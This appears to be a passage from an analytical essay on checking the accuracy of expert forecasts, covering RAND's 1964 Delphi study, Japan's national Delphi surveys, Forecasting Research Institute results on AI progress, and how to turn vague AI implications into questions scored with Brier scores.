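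A fair test would give all 75 issues, in random order, to judges who don't know which ones the scan chose. Organisers who kept the long list would need few resources to run it. The judges should also name the decade's biggest developments that weren't on the list, because scoring the list can't reveal important issues that nobody submitted.

A 2020 scan of bioengineering, led by Luke Kemp, used a similar process with 38 participants and sorted its 20 final issues by when they would matter most: within five years, in five to ten years, or later. These time frames are useful because they tell a reviewer when to check each issue. The first group, due by 2025, included designing proteins to perform a chosen function, a field that has since advanced greatly with the help of AI. But the scan didn't define how much progress would count, so a reviewer would have to decide that afterwards, already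 knowing what had happened.

### RAND's forecasts from 1964

Delphi studies often ask for dates, which makes their forecasts easier to check. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), 82 people, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, answered up to four questionnaires on subjects such as automation, space and war. For each development, the researchers worked out the year by which each panellist thought it had a 50% chance of happening, and reported the median.

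Some medians moved a long way between rounds. The median for drugs that change personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Over those rounds, the researchers had reworded the question from "control drugs" to socially accepted use, and some panellists had joined or left. The researchers admitted they could only guess why the median shifted.

In *The Delphi Method*, Theodore Gordon (2016) looks back at the forecasts and lists 13 that were on target, including automated translation, artificial organs and central data banks, and five big misses, including fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars. He calls the review cursory. It is also generous, because it counts oral contraceptives as a success even though American doctors had been prescribing them since 1960.

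Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used a much stricter test. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so an event forecast in 1964 for 1984 had to happen between 1978 and 1990. If the forecast gave a range of years, the event had to fall inside it. Only 10 or 11 (16% to 18%) of the 61 forecasts that Mullins could check from the RAND study succeeded; two tables in the analysis give different counts.

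Most of the failed forecasts were far off. After Mullins removed outliers, 58 expert forecasts remained, nearly all from the RAND study, and only 19 of the predicted events had happened. For those 19, the predicted date was wrong by ten years on average, and the event came before that date more often than after it.

Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. The experts succeeded 17% of the time, but Mullins still concluded that every forecasting method beats guessing. Mullins's test doesn't support this, because it could only show whether a method was significantly *worse* than guessing. For the experts, 58 forecasts were too few to show even that. The 21% is also debatable, because it depends on how many years a random guesser could choose from.

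Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, three times as often as the experts' forecasts. But half of those trend forecasts came from a single United Nations projection of urban and rural populations, which change fairly steadily. They are easier to predict than, for example, the date of fusion power, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

Herman Kahn's forecasts have also had mixed results. He and Anthony Wiener listed 100 likely innovations in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that they expected 90% to 95% of these to come true and that about 45% did. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the same book and counted 12 successes (38%).

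Hit rates like these are hard to interpret without knowing how confident the forecasters were. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they gave their predictions a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave them 90%. Kahn and Wiener's 45% is therefore a clearer failure than the RAND panel's 16%, even though it is much higher.

### Japan's 70%

Japan has run a national Delphi survey of science and technology about every five years since 1971. In each of the first five, between 1,300 and 2,500 experts answered questions on 644 to 1,149 topics. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of these topics had come true by the time expert panels assessed them for the ninth survey.

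That sounds far better than RAND's 16%, but the panels used a much easier test. They counted topics that were only partly realised, and they didn't compare the predicted year with the actual one. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) separates full from partial success roughly 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
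|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% |

For the fifth survey, from the early 1990s, a headline figure of 68% would consist mostly of partial successes, some of them slight. By the end of 2009, for example, the panels considered both "artificial intelligence technology that mimics the thought process in the brain" and humanity's efforts to balance the earth's heat budget partly realised.

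Experts in successive surveys repeatedly pushed back their forecasts for some developments. In 1977 they expected a practical way to stop cancers spreading by 1993. The expected date moved to 2002 or 2005 in the fourth survey and 2007 or 2011 in the fifth, depending on which panel answered, and to 2023 in the ninth.

Others came sooner than expected. Just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts answering the sixth survey predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015. Yokoo blames the use of medians, which can hide a far-sighted minority. This explanation may be right, but a reader in 1996 couldn't have known which minority to believe.

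Yokoo also reports that topics with low importance ratings were generally less likely to come true, although information technology was a partial exception, with several low-rated topics that did. This finding is some of the best evidence that importance ratings can carry information about the future, because it compares high-rated topics with low-rated ones, which wasn't possible in the conservation review. But it doesn't show that the experts foresaw anything, because governments and companies spend more on research they consider important, and the surveys were meant to inform policy.

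A ranking of AI's implications would probably benefit less from this effect because some implications are harms, such as corrupted court rulings. People who rate a harm as important will try to prevent it instead of trying to bring it about, as they would with a vaccine. If they succeed, the highest-rated implication could be among the least likely to happen.

### What forecasters expected of AI

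Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people estimate risks to humanity and answer shorter-term questions. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or climate change. Others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

The largest surprises came from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

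| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result was a surprise of 5.4 bits (as defined earlier) for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the specialists. These figures come from probabilities that people wrote down years before the event, unlike surprise ratings from a workshop.

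The four results weren't independent, because the same advances in language models produced all of them. If they had been, the superforecasters' numbers would have given the combination a 1-in-30,000 chance. The table mostly records one large mistake about the speed of AI progress, not four separate ones, but that mistake would affect nearly every item in a workshop on AI.

The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. Specialists predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

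The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. This pattern fits the Austrian finding that people with the most expertise tend to be the most optimistic about their subject. The AI researchers' better results in 2022 may therefore reflect optimism that happened to be right, which would be a weak reason for an organiser to trust them.

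Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the extended trend.

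People's accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought human extinction or other disasters were by 2100. Organisers therefore can't yet use short-term accuracy to decide which participants' long-term worries deserve the most weight.

#### The expert panel since 2025

The institute began a regular survey of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040.

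A single deadline doesn't show how early the experts thought this could happen. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% a year, or less than 10% by the end of 2026, but the experts might have given a quite different figure for 2026 if asked. Asking about several dates, such as 2027, 2030 and 2040, would have settled this.

The median also hides a lot of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

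A regular panel can repeat a question, and when the wording stays the same, a change in the answers is much more likely to reflect a change of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the panel repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's effect on society by 2040.

Wording can cause problems even with a professional panel. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), pointed out that the institute had instead asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to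 call it rapid, would answer 23% to that question even though they see a 0% chance of rapid progress.

One strength of the original question is that the institute can settle it by counting the panel's answers in 2030. It made the panel the judge because "rapid progress" is too vague to check directly. The institute's mistake was to describe the expected share of votes as a probability.

### Turning an implication into a question

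Vaguely worded forecasts are hard to check, even for people who are paid to do it. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) compares a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 with a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by the same year. We can tell that the first was only about 10 parts per million too high, but not whether the second was right, because it doesn't define a high-IQ machine.

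The RAND researchers had defined one in their questionnaire on automation, which asked about a machine that could answer the printed questions in standard IQ tests and score above 150. The vaguer phrase is probably someone's summary of that item.

Most workshop implications are like the summary. For "judges can no longer trust audio and video evidence", a version that can be scored might be:

*By 31 December 2030, will the Court of Appeal of England and Wales have overturned a criminal conviction because the prosecution relied on a recording that AI had generated or altered?*

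| | Original implication | Scorable question |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | 31 December 2030 |
| Place | Not stated | England and Wales |
| Threshold | "Can no longer trust" | One overturned conviction |
| Evidence | Not stated | The court's published judgments |
| Who decides unclear cases | Nobody | A lawyer named in advance |

The new question covers much less than the original. Judges could stop trusting recordings without the Court of Appeal overturning a conviction, or the court could overturn one while trust in recordings stayed high. A second question could ask whether more than half of the judges in a 2030 survey of at least 200 will say they would not convict on a recording alone. That is closer to what participants meant, but someone has to commit to running the survey.

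Participants then give probabilities, which the organisers can score when the answer is known. A common method is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better:

| Participant | Probability | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| AI researcher | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
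| Someone with no idea | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

This method rewards honesty. If the researcher believes 40%, reporting it gives an expected score of 0.24 (0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16), where lower is better. Copying the judge's 10% would give a worse expected score of 0.33 (0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01).

One outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts well, because the judge's 10% could be reasonable even if the conviction is overturned. Organisers need a few dozen questions, ideally including some that resolve within a year or two, so that participants can learn from the results while they still remember the workshop. They can write two or three questions for each of the top ten implications and for each of ten that received few votes. They could then compare high-ranked with low-ranked items, which the conservation scientists couldn't do from their published 15.
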